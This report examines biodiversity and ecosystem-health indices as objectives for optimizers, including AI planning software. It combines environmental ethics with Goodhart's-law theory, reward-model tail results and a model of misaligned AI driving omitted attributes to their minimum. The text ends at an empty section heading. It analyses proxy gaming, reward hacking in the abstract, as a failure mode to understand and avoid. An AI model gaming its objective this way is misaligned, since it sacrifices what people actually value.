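# Ecosystem health and biodiversity indices as optimization targets

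## What the indices measure and what it means to optimize one

A biodiversity index is a single number that summarises the state of living nature in an area such as a field, a country or the whole planet. Ecologists compute it from many measurements, such as counts of animals, lists of plant species or satellite maps of land use. Governments, companies and conservation bodies use it to judge whether nature there has improved or declined. The Biodiversity Intactness Index and the Living Planet Index are among the best known. Scores of ecosystem health or ecological integrity serve a similar purpose, as do natural capital accounts, which treat nature as a stock of assets and often give its value in money.

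Biodiversity has no natural unit, and no instrument measures it directly. The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2024), the international standard for ecosystem accounts, uses the definition in the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on the subject: the variability among living organisms, including variety within species, between species and of ecosystems. Scholes and Biggs, who proposed an index in *A biodiversity intactness index* (2005), wrote that a workable indicator was hard to find largely because biodiversity has many dimensions. They also listed the Convention's criteria for a good indicator, which should be scientifically sound, respond to change at the scales on which policy works, allow comparison with a baseline and a target, be usable in models of the future, and be affordable.

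A number that meets those criteria is nearly usable as a goal, since it comes with a baseline, a target and a method for projecting how an action would change it. But a number that describes nature well may still be a poor goal, and the gap between describing nature well and being a good goal grows with the power of the AI system, planning software or institution pursuing it.

### A meadow in numbers

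In a hypothetical English hay meadow, wardens count six species, and a survey gives the figures for the same ground a century ago.

| Species | Then | Now | Now ÷ then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowslip | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Oxeye daisy | 300 | 600 | 2.00 |
| Meadow brown butterfly | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Field vole | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Skylark | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Garden lupin | 0 | 210 | – |
| **All individuals** | **1,000** | **1,100** | **1.10** |

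Abundance is the number of individuals, either of one species or of all species. Total abundance has risen by 10%. Species richness is the number of species, which is five in both columns. Composition is which species are present and in what proportions, and it has changed a lot. Cowslips have fallen from 40% of all individuals to about 9%, daisies have risen from 30% to about 55%, a garden plant has arrived, and a bird has disappeared.

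The lupin is an alien species, meaning that people brought it to the area, on purpose or by accident, while native species arrived without human help. Scholes and Biggs leave alien species out of their index. Without the lupins, the meadow's count is 890 individuals, 11% fewer than before.

Two further terms, structure and function, do not appear in a table of counts. Structure is the physical arrangement of the place, including the height of the grass, the tussocks, the bare patches and the hedge. A farmer who mows in May instead of July may leave every plant alive and still remove the cover in which skylarks nest. Function is what the ecosystem does, such as growing plant matter, rotting it down, pollinating flowers and holding water. Lupins alter function too, because bacteria in their roots add nitrogen to the soil.

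Abundance and richness can also diverge on a much larger scale than one field. For seven countries of southern Africa, Scholes and Biggs estimated that about 84% (±7 percentage points) of the pre-colonial number of wild organisms remained in 2000, along with over 99% of the species. A species count alone would have missed nearly all of the decline in abundance. The 84% figure rests mostly on specialists' estimates of how much each kind of land use had reduced each group of animals or plants.

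The "then" column is the reference state, the past or little-disturbed condition against which an index compares a site. Scholes and Biggs choose the landscape before modern industrial society altered it. Because hardly anyone counted wildlife at that time, they use present-day populations in large protected areas as a proxy, and they allow a particular baseline year for regions that people had transformed long before. The Living Planet Index starts from 1970. The choice is harder for the meadow than the table suggests, since a hay meadow exists only because people keep cutting it. If the reference state were the woodland that probably stood there earlier, the cowslips and skylarks would count as departures from it, and more counting could not show which reference state is the right one.

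Even with the reference state fixed, the same meadow scores differently depending on the index. Its total abundance is 110% of its former level, its species richness is 100% and its native abundance is 89%. The ratios of current to former abundance for the five native species average 75%. If each ratio is capped at 100%, so that the extra daisies don't count, the average drops to 55%.

### The candidate indices

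*Overcoming limitations in selection guidelines for state-of-nature metrics in corporate assessments*, a 2026 preprint by Sanchez-Ortiz, Stimpson and colleagues, reviews eight frameworks and tools that help companies report on biodiversity, and describes a large and growing pool of candidate metrics. One of the frameworks, from the Nature Positive Initiative, divides the state of nature into four components: the extent of ecosystems, their condition, the extinction risk of species and the size of species' populations. Most of the indices relevant to this report describe condition or populations, or combine information on several components.

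The indices also differ in how directly they rely on fieldwork. The Living Planet Index uses records of animal populations, almost 36,000 of them according to Our World in Data's *How the Living Planet project helps us understand changes* (2021), which its publisher updated in October 2026. A site can have a mean species abundance (MSA) score even if nobody has visited it. GLOBIO, the computer model that produces the score, takes maps of six human pressures on land, including land use, roads, hunting and nitrogen pollution, and applies relationships that its developers derived from biodiversity databases. The Natural History Museum's *Biodiversity Intactness Index*, a later version of the measure that Scholes and Biggs proposed, also combines statistical models of field data with maps of human pressure. An optimizer can raise a modelled index only by changing the model's inputs, whatever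 else happens on the ground.

The table lists the candidate indices. Its last column shows whether each has a maximum, because a search for higher scores ends when it reaches the maximum and otherwise has no natural stopping point.

| Index | What goes in | Unit | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity Intactness Index (BII), 2005 version | Abundance of native species relative to a reference state, averaged over species and land area | Per cent | No strict one; single ratios can exceed 100% |
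| BII, Natural History Museum version | Modelled total abundance, and similarity of composition to near-undisturbed sites | Per cent | 100% on the published scale |
| Mean species abundance (MSA) | Abundance of each reference species relative to an undisturbed state, with no credit for increases | Number from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Integrity and condition scores | Measurements of composition, structure and function on a common scale | Points, or a number from 0 to 1 | Usually, at the reference state |
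| Species richness | List of species present | Number of species | None fixed; the supply of species sets the limit |
| Phylogenetic diversity | List of species and their evolutionary tree | Branch length, often in millions of years | None fixed; the supply of species sets the limit |
| Functional diversity | List of species and their traits, such as size or diet | Varies with the formula | Varies with the formula |
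| Living Planet Index (LPI) | Changes in monitored vertebrate populations | Level relative to 1970 | None |
| Natural capital accounts | Area and condition of ecosystems, the services they supply, and prices | Hectares, condition scores, currency | Total area is fixed; money value has no limit |

Natural capital accounts take up one row but are a set of linked ledgers. WetlandInfo, an Australian reference site on wetlands, lists five core accounts in the United Nations system, and the first two cover extent and condition. In the extent account, the areas of all ecosystem types must add up to the area of the territory, so more forest generally means less of another ecosystem type. The monetary accounts don't have to add up to a fixed total.

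The LPI is a geometric mean of the changes in the monitored populations, so a population that doubles cancels one that halves, whatever their sizes (Our World in Data, 2024). It currently shows an average decline of 73% since 1970. About half of the populations are stable or growing, though many readers take the figure to mean that most or all wildlife is in decline.

### Reading a number and maximizing it

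Misreading the LPI does not affect the animals unless somebody acts on the mistake. Using an index as a goal is a different activity, and describing it requires a few terms. An objective is a quantity to raise or lower. An optimizer is anything that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on an objective. It need not have desires or awareness. A program that places nature reserves on a map is an optimizer, and so is a ministry that redraws its farm subsidies each year to raise a national bird index. Some optimizers are much stronger than others, depending on how many actions they can compare and how well they can predict the results. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value. If the wardens care about the living community of the meadow, every figure computed from their table is a proxy for it.

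Suppose a program manages the meadow to maximize total abundance, and it compares three plans. Leaving the meadow alone would keep the total at 1,100. Digging out the lupins and mowing later would bring back the cowslips and skylarks and return the total to about 1,000. Sowing oxeye daisies across the whole meadow would raise it to 3,000. The program chooses the daisies, even if all its predictions are correct and its counts are exact.

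When the wardens only monitored total abundance, a rise was some evidence of a good year, because the usual causes of a rise, such as good weather or a neighbour giving up insecticide, tend to help many species at once. The program chooses an action only for its effect on the total, which breaks the connection between a rise and a good year.

Many uses of real indices fall between these two cases. The Natural History Museum says an advantage of its BII is that it can be projected under future management decisions, so businesses and policymakers can evaluate different strategies. A landowner who runs five plans through such a model and adopts the one with the highest score is optimizing, but only weakly, because there are few options and a person who knows the land has looked at each. Software that picks the highest-scoring of millions of land-use maps does the same thing without a person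 reviewing each option.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, gives the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about examination performance: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), examines the auditing of British universities and argues that audits do more than monitor an institution and can endanger its life.

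A vocabulary test illustrates Goodhart's law. To estimate how many words her pupils understand, a teacher picks 50 at random from a list of 10,000. A pupil who gets 40 right probably knows around 8,000. Then the school begins to pay a bonus for high marks and keeps the same 50 words every year. The teacher drills them, the pupil scores 50 out of 50, and the estimate rises to 10,000 although he has learned only ten more words. This happens without anyone falsifying a mark. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, however, and how much a measure loses accuracy depends on the case. With 50 fresh words each year, the test would remain far more accurate, because the easiest way to raise the score would be to learn more words. Deliberate gaming is also only one of several reasons a measure can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure.

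### Why anyone would want such a target

One reason to give an index to an optimizer despite that risk comes from the ethics of artificial intelligence, where much of the work asks how to make AI systems act on human values. Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, argue that this work neglects nonhumans, which merit moral consideration, meaning that people should value them for their own sake. In a summary of the paper, Owe (2021) reports that 76 of 84 published sets of AI ethics principles and 40 of 45 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence gave no attention to nonhumans. Two academic handbooks gave nonhumans dedicated attention only when discussing the moral status of AI systems. These counts are five years old, but the criticism is still current. Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok (2025), in *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence*,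 find it misplaced to put humans at the centre in an ecological crisis.

Owe gives an example of a stronger principle, under which the main objective of AI would be to enhance the wellbeing and flourishing of all sentient life and of the natural environment. Developers can't program this principle directly. For human values, they can partly get around this problem by asking people which of two answers they prefer, or by inferring what people want from what they choose. A hen can also show a preference by walking into one pen rather than another. But a meadow can't make choices or report preferences, and there is no good evidence that it has experiences, although the voles in it may well have them. Owe notes that some of the proposed techniques for building human values into AI do not apply to nonhumans.

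A developer could ask people what they want for the meadow. That is workable and may be enough for many purposes, but how much the meadow counts then depends on how much the people sampled care about it. An index may avoid some of this dependence, although people still choose its species, weights and reference state. Its inputs come from the site or from maps, software can compare its values across millions of plans, and ecologists have already defined it.

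Owe and Baum do not propose an index as the objective of an AI system. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the research group behind their paper, says on its page about the paper that they set aside how much consideration nonhumans should get relative to humans. Any single objective covering both has to answer that question with a number. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, Baum and Owe (2023) call the human-centred view of alignment possibly problematic but concede that the alternatives may be hard to implement. They want environmental ethicists and computer scientists to work on the problem together.

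## What environmental ethics values in nature

Environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people should treat the natural world, became a distinct field in the early 1970s. In *The Ethics of the Environment*, Attfield (2008) recounts a thought experiment that Richard Routley presented in 1973, in one of the field's founding papers. The last man on Earth, about to die, cuts down a tree for no good reason. Routley judged that the man acts wrongly even though nobody will be left to miss the tree, and concluded that trees have value independent of people. John Passmore and Thomas Hill suggested instead that the man infringes a human ideal, so the wrong has nothing to do with the tree's value. In *Duties to Endangered Species*, Rolston (1995) objects to this kind of reply, arguing that nobody would need a prohibition against destroying something that had no value.

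Philosophers who agree with Routley may still disagree about what an index should count. One may value the individual tree, another its species, another the whole forest, and another the fact that nobody planted the forest, and each of these calls for a different measurement.

### Communities, species and organisms

The American conservationist Aldo Leopold valued the living community as a whole, the kind of view philosophers call ecocentric. *The Land Ethic* (Leopold, 1949) opens with Odysseus, who hanged a dozen slave-girls without raising any question of right and wrong, because they were property. Leopold thought land was still treated this way, and he proposed extending ethics to soils, waters, plants and animals as one community, with people as ordinary members. He held that people act rightly when they help maintain the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of this community, and wrongly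 when they do the opposite.

Leopold seems to have meant by "integrity" mainly that the community keeps its native members. He doubted that more than 5% of Wisconsin's 22,000 native higher plants and animals had any economic use, but he thought the rest were entitled to continue too, because he believed the community's stability depended on its integrity. Attfield finds it unclear how to tell where one ecosystem ends and another begins, let alone whether an ecosystem has integrity. None of the candidate indices measures beauty.

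Leopold also gave a reason to distrust abundance as a sign of healthy land. He pictured land as a pyramid in which energy flows upwards from soil to plants, then to insects, birds and rodents, and finally to large carnivores. When settlers convert land, they release its stored energy, and both wild and tame life may flourish for a time. This growth is deceptive because the land is using up its reserves, yet a total-abundance index would rise during those years.

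In *The land ethic*, Callicott revises Leopold's maxim. Leopold wrote when ecologists thought that nature tended towards a steady balance, but they now treat fire, storm and drought as normal. Callicott therefore judges human disturbance by its scale. Extinction is natural, but the current rate is far above normal. Tornadoes are violent but strike small, scattered areas, whereas industrial forestry is widespread and regular. Under his new maxim, people may disturb the biotic community "only at normal spatial and temporal scales". A single survey can't show whether anyone has complied, and even the meadow's two surveys, a century apart, don't show whether the skylarks dwindled over decades or vanished in one season.

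Critics have accused the land ethic of something close to fascism, since it appears to sacrifice individuals to the community. William Aiken concluded that it would give humans a duty to eliminate 90% of their own number. Callicott replies that Leopold meant the land ethic to add to older duties, including respect for human rights. He offers two rules for settling conflicts between duties. Duties to older and closer communities come first, unless the more distant duty protects a stronger interest. He applies these rules to the old-growth forests of the American Northwest, where logging threatened the spotted owl with extinction. The loggers belong to the closer community, but the owl's survival as a species outweighs their jobs, since others could compensate them for the loss. The loggers would have come first if saving the forest had required killing them.

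The rules leave a lot to judgement, because Callicott gives no scale for comparing the interest of a species with that of a person. Aiken's conclusion would roughly follow if the integrity of the biotic community were the only goal, and Callicott avoids it only because he keeps other duties in force. Callicott, one of the land ethic's main defenders, would therefore reject even a perfect index of integrity as a sole objective.

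Rolston treats a species as a living historical form, a line of descent that passes through individual organisms and outlasts them. He considers the individual a token of a type, and the type more important. He argues that people ought to preserve the process that forms species more than the species themselves, though the process can't continue without some of the species it has produced. In a 1985 article, he described the wrong of extinction as stopping this historical flow. Keeping every species of a meadow only in a frozen seed bank would preserve the full species list but halt nearly everything that Rolston values.

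One of Rolston's examples is *Bidens bidentoides*, a tidal-shore beggar's-tick with sticky seeds. It is increasingly rare, looks much like its common relatives and has no known use, yet he thinks it is good in its own right. He also concedes that botanists disagree about which plants form a species. Two rare mallows, one in Illinois and one in Virginia, may be two species or one. The botanists' decision would change the species count without any change in the plants. Rolston answers that lines of descent are real even where their edges are fuzzy, much as mountains are.

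Taylor (1981), in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, defends a life-centred, or biocentric, theory, in which people adopt an attitude of respect for nature and follow moral rules that express it. Anderson explains that for Taylor an organism has inherent worth if and only if it has a good of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. According to the lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature"*, he attaches worth to individual organisms and not to species or ecosystems because only individuals are alive. All organisms, including humans, have equal worth on this view.

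Taylor's rules concern how people treat each organism. Abundance counts individual organisms but doesn't measure how they are treated. If people killed the meadow's 90 voles and released 90 others, the count would stay the same. Taylor's view is also hard to reconcile with killing feral animals to save a rare plant, a common practice that Callicott defends.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess combined concern for living things with concern for the whole. His 1973 paper *The Shallow and the Deep, Long-Range Ecology Movement* gave deep ecology its name and contrasted it with a shallow movement that fights pollution and resource depletion for the sake of people in rich countries. Naess held that all forms of life have, in principle, an equal right to live and blossom. He added "in principle" because any realistic way of living involves some killing. He also valued diversity and complexity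 but gave no formula for weighing them against one another, so anyone building an index on his view would have to choose the weights.

### The forgery argument

A place's origin may also be part of what makes it valuable. In his 1982 essay *Faking Nature*, Elliot compared restored land with forged art to argue that even a flawless restoration loses something.

1. A company wants to clear coastal dunes and mine the sand for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone agrees that the dunes have value apart from their usefulness. The company promises to rebuild them, and claims that creating something of equal value later makes up for the destruction. Elliot calls this claim the restoration thesis.
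2. Real restorations usually fail, in Elliot's opinion, but suppose that this one succeeds so well that close inspection can't detect the mining.
3. If the dunes were valuable only for features such as their variety of species, whatever the explanation for those features, the restoration thesis would be true. An opponent needs a source of value that engineers can't copy.
4. Origin is such a source in other cases. The owner of a sculpture would not accept an exact replica as full compensation for the original. Someone who receives a copy of a lost Vermeer is disappointed on learning what it is. And someone who treasures a delicate carving will stop treasuring it on discovering that the maker killed a person for the bone.
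5. People value wild places partly for their origin too. They value them because human activity has not shaped them and because they have an unbroken causal connection with the past.
6. The rebuilt dunes lack that connection, so they are worth less than the old ones, though they may still be worth a great deal.

One objection to Elliot's view is that two things exactly alike must be equally valuable. He replies that this assumes what is in dispute, that nothing outside the present landscape can affect its value. He does not claim that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural, and he accepts that transforming a barren landscape into a richer one may improve it. Another objection is that national parks are artificial too, because governments draw their boundaries and keep people from altering them. Elliot replies that preventing damage preserves a landscape's continuity with the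 past, which repairing damage does not restore.

The comparison with art is weaker in one respect, because people judge paintings partly by the painter's intentions and nature has none. Elliot concedes this but thinks that informed judgement about origins plays a part in both cases. He had long admired a stand of tall, evenly spaced mountain ash, a kind of eucalyptus. He valued it less after learning that somebody had planted it to replace a burnt forest, and that the even spacing was a sign of planting.

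Even an index that used everything about a site's present state would give an old forest and its perfect replica the same score. If a site's value also depends on its history, no such index can match that value in every case. Better instruments would not help, because the two sites do not differ in anything an instrument could record.

Suppose a planning program compares leaving a forest alone with mining it and then restoring it perfectly. If it scores only the final state, the plans tie, and any income from the mine makes mining the higher-scoring plan. Averaging the score over the whole period would penalise the years of bare ground but not the loss of continuity. A designer could instead add a variable for history, such as the number of years since anyone last cleared the site. Clearing the forest would reset that number to zero, and restoration couldn't bring it back, so leaving old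 forest standing would score higher on this variable.

### Wildness and the replies to Elliot

Eric Katz objects to restoration on different grounds. The lecture notes *Eric Katz, "The Big Lie"* summarise his charge that restorers act out a dream of mastering nature, with the same faith in technical fixes that caused the damage. He compares restoration to putting furniture over a stain in the carpet. Hettinger, in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, quotes him as calling restored nature an artifact that serves human satisfactions. Hettinger also cites Stanley Kane, who objects that restorers leave no place free of human control, since they decide when nature will burn and which plants may grow.

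*The Liberation of Humanity and Nature* (Katz, 2002) describes nature's liberation as the continuation of human non-interference in natural processes. Wildness in this sense is awkward to optimize, because the more closely a program steers a meadow towards a high score, the less wild the meadow becomes, whatever the score measures. A program could still raise a wildness score by withdrawing from a place.

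Several replies limit these arguments. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with forgery. He separates malicious restorations, which serve as an excuse for new destruction, as in the dunes, from benevolent ones, which repair old harm and aren't used to justify more. Light's distinction fits the planning problem well, because a program that trades standing forest for future replicas is malicious restoration in his sense, even though no malice is involved. Hettinger adds that restoration can help nature itself and need not be human-centred. He also points out that Katz favours some restoration despite calling it a big lie.

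Elliot concedes that the loss of origin is one consideration among many and may be outweighed, and that conservationists do better in practice to argue that restorations fail. His examples also show more clearly that people care about origins than that they are right to. A reader who feels no disappointment about the copied Vermeer will find little in the essay to change their mind. But even a reader who gives origin no value of its own has a practical reason to record a site's history. Real indices measure a small part of a site, and an old forest is likely to contain soil organisms and relationships that nobody has listed, so its origin is evidence of what the survey missed.

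Wildness and history can also vary independently. Elliot takes "natural" to mean roughly unmodified by human activity, and says most rural landscapes are highly non-natural. By that definition, the hay meadow would have little wildness, but generations of hay-cutting give it a long continuity. Ploughing it up and sowing the same flowers again would break that continuity while leaving the meadow about as natural as before.

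### Doubts about biodiversity, and the convergence thesis

Some philosophers doubt that biodiversity is the right thing to measure. In *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* (2012), Donald Maier finds the standard reasons for valuing it inadequate. Carlos Santana, in *Save the Planet: Eliminate Biodiversity* (2014), argues that conservationists should drop the concept and directly assess what people value in living things, such as beauty or usefulness, because variety is a poor measure of these values. In *Defending Biodiversity* (2017), Jonathan Newman, Gary Varner and Stefan Linquist find that arguments from human benefit justify protecting some species and ecosystems, but fewer than many environmentalists want to protect.

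Sahotra Sarkar offers a more modest defence of the concept of biodiversity. Like the philosopher Bryan Norton, he holds that biodiversity matters to people partly because encountering it can change what they want. He also holds that people must decide which parts of living variety deserve protection in a given place, since biology alone does not determine the answer. That makes biodiversity usable for planning, but Santana's worry remains, because the disputed value judgement moves into the choice of what to count, which an optimizer would take as given.

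McShane (2007) names Norton among the critics who think debates about intrinsic value, the value a thing has in its own right, distract from more important issues. One reason to think so is Norton's convergence thesis, which holds that people who value nature only for human ends, if they take a broad and long view of those ends, will support the same policies as people who value nature for its own sake. If Norton is right, optimizing an index of long-run human benefit should lead to much the same plans as optimizing an index of ecological integrity.

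The thesis is plausible for most choices that governments now face, because people depend on ecosystems that they only partly understand. Rolston gives two prudential reasons for caution. Biologists have tested few plants for their uses, and losing species is like popping rivets from an aeroplane in flight. Both reasons rest on ignorance or on the lack of substitutes. A planner who doesn't know which species an ecosystem needs should keep them all.

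A strong optimizer might remove both conditions. For example, a program designed to provide a town with clean water, food and flood protection as reliably as possible might predict that forty well-chosen species and a pumping station would outperform a marsh with four hundred species. If its predictions are right, the argument from rivets no longer protects the other species, including the rare beggar's-tick, from being removed. Leopold anticipated something similar in 1949, when he complained that hydroponic crops and synthetic substitutes for leather and wool would suit the modern person very well.

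Norton could answer that human interests include more than clean water and food. People also want wild places to exist, and a broad human-centred view would include that wish. An example in Elliot's essay can be used to test this answer. John, who loves wilderness, is connected to a machine that gives him the experience of hiking through it. Later he is taken blindfolded to a forest of plastic trees. He is fooled both times. If human interests consist of experiences, John has lost nothing, and a program could satisfy him without any wilderness. If they include his wish that the wilderness exist, he has lost what he wanted, and convergence still holds. But then the human-centred objective must itself include a measure of real wilderness, and it is difficult to decide what counts as real. Convergence among today's policies is therefore weak evidence about what would happen when a program can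 reach states that no government has considered.

### Values already in the metrics

An optimizer with an index of nature as its objective could diverge from human interests in the opposite way, by removing people. Bocchi, in *Metrics in Biodiversity Conservation and the Value-Free Ideal*, argues that standard measures already favor excluding people. She disputes the belief that metrics such as species abundance or the percentage of land under protection only describe nature, with value judgements left to politicians. She identifies three assumptions behind leaving people out of these metrics.

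The measures assume a clear line between humans and the environment, although many prized landscapes are partly human work. Research has found, for example, that plant domestication by pre-Columbian peoples strongly influenced the tree communities of today's Amazon. The measures also treat a landscape without people as the most desirable. Bocchi finds this assumption in baselines that use pre-industrial conditions as the best state of nature. Finally, the measures exclude cultural diversity from biodiversity, even though few conservationists would dismiss the cultural variety of whale songs.

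Scholes and Biggs's index shows why the baseline matters. It used large protected areas to represent the pre-industrial landscape. Bocchi cites an estimate that conservation displaced between 900,000 and 14.4 million people in Africa, most of them between 1970 and 2000. The range is very wide, but it suggests that some benchmark landscapes may be empty of people partly because their residents were evicted.

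Her main case is a map by Bernardo Strassburg and colleagues of the places where restoration would achieve most. They chose areas to avoid extinctions, store carbon and keep costs low, and many of the highest-priority areas overlap with land that indigenous people use or inhabit. Forrest Fleischman and colleagues objected that choosing these three goals was normative and ignored the rights and well-being of residents. Strassburg's team replied that their map was not meant to be used without considering social and ethical trade-offs. They added that it is clear which direction counts as better for each of the three goals, but deciding whether a social or cultural factor should raise or lower an area's priority can be arbitrary.

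Bocchi argues persuasively that choosing the goals involved values. Her second assumption is harder to establish from the metrics alone, because leaving people out of a table may only mean that another body is supposed to consider them, though this defence depends on that body doing so. In an optimizer's objective, an omitted factor has a weight of zero, so the program will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in any factor that is included. The omission she criticises is therefore more serious in an objective than in a monitoring report.

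Including social, cultural and political factors can change how successful a conservation project appears. Bocchi describes a study by Gruber and colleagues that reassessed projects using a matrix with these factors. Projects in Costa Rica, the Mekong Valley and the Congo Basin that had counted as successes on conventional measures looked less successful. The matrix also relies on value judgements, such as how much weight to give culture.

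### Six tests for an index

These theories can't be combined into one correct index, and some of them conflict, but they suggest tests that apply to any index. Each test compares two places that differ in only one feature and checks whether their scores differ. If the scores are the same, the index gives an optimizer no incentive to protect that feature.

- Identity of species: one meadow has ten skylarks, and the other has ten birds of a common species in their place.
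- History: one forest is centuries old, and the other is a perfect replica on a former mine.
- Wildness: the same animals live in both places, but in one of them keepers decide where they feed and when they breed.
- Function: the counts match, but in one place the plants set seed and dead matter rots into soil, while in the other staff replant every year and truck in fertiliser.
- Individual organisms: each place always has 90 voles, but in one of them somebody kills and replaces the voles every month.
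- Human relations with a place: villagers cut the hay in one meadow, as their families have done for generations, and in the other a contractor cuts it after their eviction.

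## How a proxy fails when it is optimized hard

When an index fails one of the six tests, the damage from optimizing it depends on how the index diverges from the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its statistical relationship with the goal. The paper's examples come mostly from schools, wind speeds and incentive schemes, so the ecological examples here are hypothetical.

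In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it. For example, a trust might send volunteers to count birds for one morning in each of 500 woods, then buy the wood with the highest count. That wood is probably good, but it probably also had fine weather and a sharp-eared volunteer that morning, so the next count is likely to be lower.

In the extremal variant, the proxy fails at scores far outside the usual range. Among a county's ordinary ponds, those with more plant growth may also have more insects. If software then searches the whole country for the pond with the most plant growth, it may pick one below a dairy farm, where slurry has fed so much algae that little else survives. This can happen because the formula fits only the middle of the range or because the system itself works differently at the extreme.

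In the causal variant, somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Butterfly numbers may indicate a rich flora because unsprayed land suits both. A manager who releases farm-bred butterflies raises the count without changing the flora.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. If a government pays landowners for every rare orchid on their land, some may plant nursery orchids just before the survey. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The second party can exploit the weaknesses behind any of the other three variants, and the variants often occur together.

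### How much a high score is worth

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each site has a true value v, and its index score is p = v + e, where e is an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, each contributes half of any given score on average:

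E[v | p] = p × 1 / (1 + 1) = p/2

If value and error each have a variance of 1, a site that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. In general, a site's average value is its score times the variance of value divided by the combined variance of value and error. If the error had a variance of 3, a site that scores 4 would be worth only 1 on average.

Despite this fault, picking the site with the highest index score is still the best choice when all scores are equally reliable, because a site scoring 4 is on average half a point better than a site scoring 3. It can be a bad choice when reliability varies. A well-surveyed site that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.4, more than double that of a poorly surveyed site that scores 4 with an error variance of 3. A planner who knows the error variances can correct for this by shrinking each score before comparing sites. *Embedded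 Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, accordingly describes regressional failure as apparently the easiest kind to overcome.

The calculation depends on large errors being extremely rare. Suppose a typing mistake adds 20 points to one site in a thousand. The formula p/2 would give a site scoring 20 an expected value of 10, but such a score almost certainly contains a typing mistake. Subtracting the 20 spurious points leaves a score of 0, so the site's expected value is 0, the same as that of a site picked at random.

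A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study an optimizer that accepts only options scoring above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. If error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options, because nearly every accepted option eventually owes its high score to error. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options instead grows without limit.

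*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. In their heavy-tailed case, the optimization effort is wasted, but the outcome is no worse than the starting point.

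Keeping an optimizer close to normal behaviour doesn't necessarily help. Developers often penalise a language model during training for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach any average reward while barely changing by this measure, because it has to produce extreme outputs only very rarely. A land planner who may alter only one site in a thousand has a similar incentive, since one site with a spurious score of 10,000 raises the average by 10 points.

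Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, programs trained to predict how people would rate an answer, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. Ecological indices may have heavier tails. In an uncapped index of abundance ratios, such as the 2005 version of the BII, a species that grew from 1 individual to 300 would contribute a ratio of 30,000%. A bounded score rules out this failure, as Kwa and colleagues note for rewards, but a bounded index can still leave out much of what people value.

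### What happens to whatever the index omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine omissions with a mathematical model of a person who gives a machine an incomplete objective. The model rests on these assumptions:

- The person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The proxy includes only some of these attributes, and more of any included attribute always raises it.
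- The attributes draw on shared resources. At the limit, raising one means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The machine pursues the proxy to its highest feasible level, and nothing else restrains it.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an included attribute and raise the proxy. It therefore would not have stopped there.

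In an invented example, an index counts plants and vertebrates but not soil animals such as worms, mites and springtails. People value the three groups equally, and the total value is the sum of their levels. The groups compete for land, water, organic matter and the manager's budget, which limits the sum of the squares of their levels to at most 300. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a limit of the same form in an example about content recommendation.

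| Stage | Plants | Vertebrates | Soil animals | Index | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 15.8 | 10 | 25.8 |
| Moderate optimization | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Strong optimization | 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 24 | 27.5 |
| Maximum | 12.25 | 12.25 | 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The index rises at every stage. True value also rises at first, because plants and vertebrates were scarce and soil animals plentiful, so a trial that stopped at the second row would have made the index look like an excellent target. True value then falls below its starting level, dropping three points as the index gains its last half-point.

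The assumptions alone don't guarantee a bad outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum may be optimal, for example when people care little about them. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Diminishing returns help to meet the first condition, since they make the hundredth unit of plants worth less than the tenth. The minimum number of soil animals is zero, so whether it is low enough to meet the second condition depends on how bad people judge a soil without animals to be.

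The assumption of competition is questionable for ecosystems. Soil animals help break down dead matter and release nutrients that plants need, so removing them may lower the plant score instead of raising it. In that case, an optimizer scored only on plants and vertebrates will keep some soil animals. As with the marsh and the pumping station, this protection lasts only until the optimizer finds a cheaper substitute, such as fertiliser.

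### Measurements of proxy and goal parting

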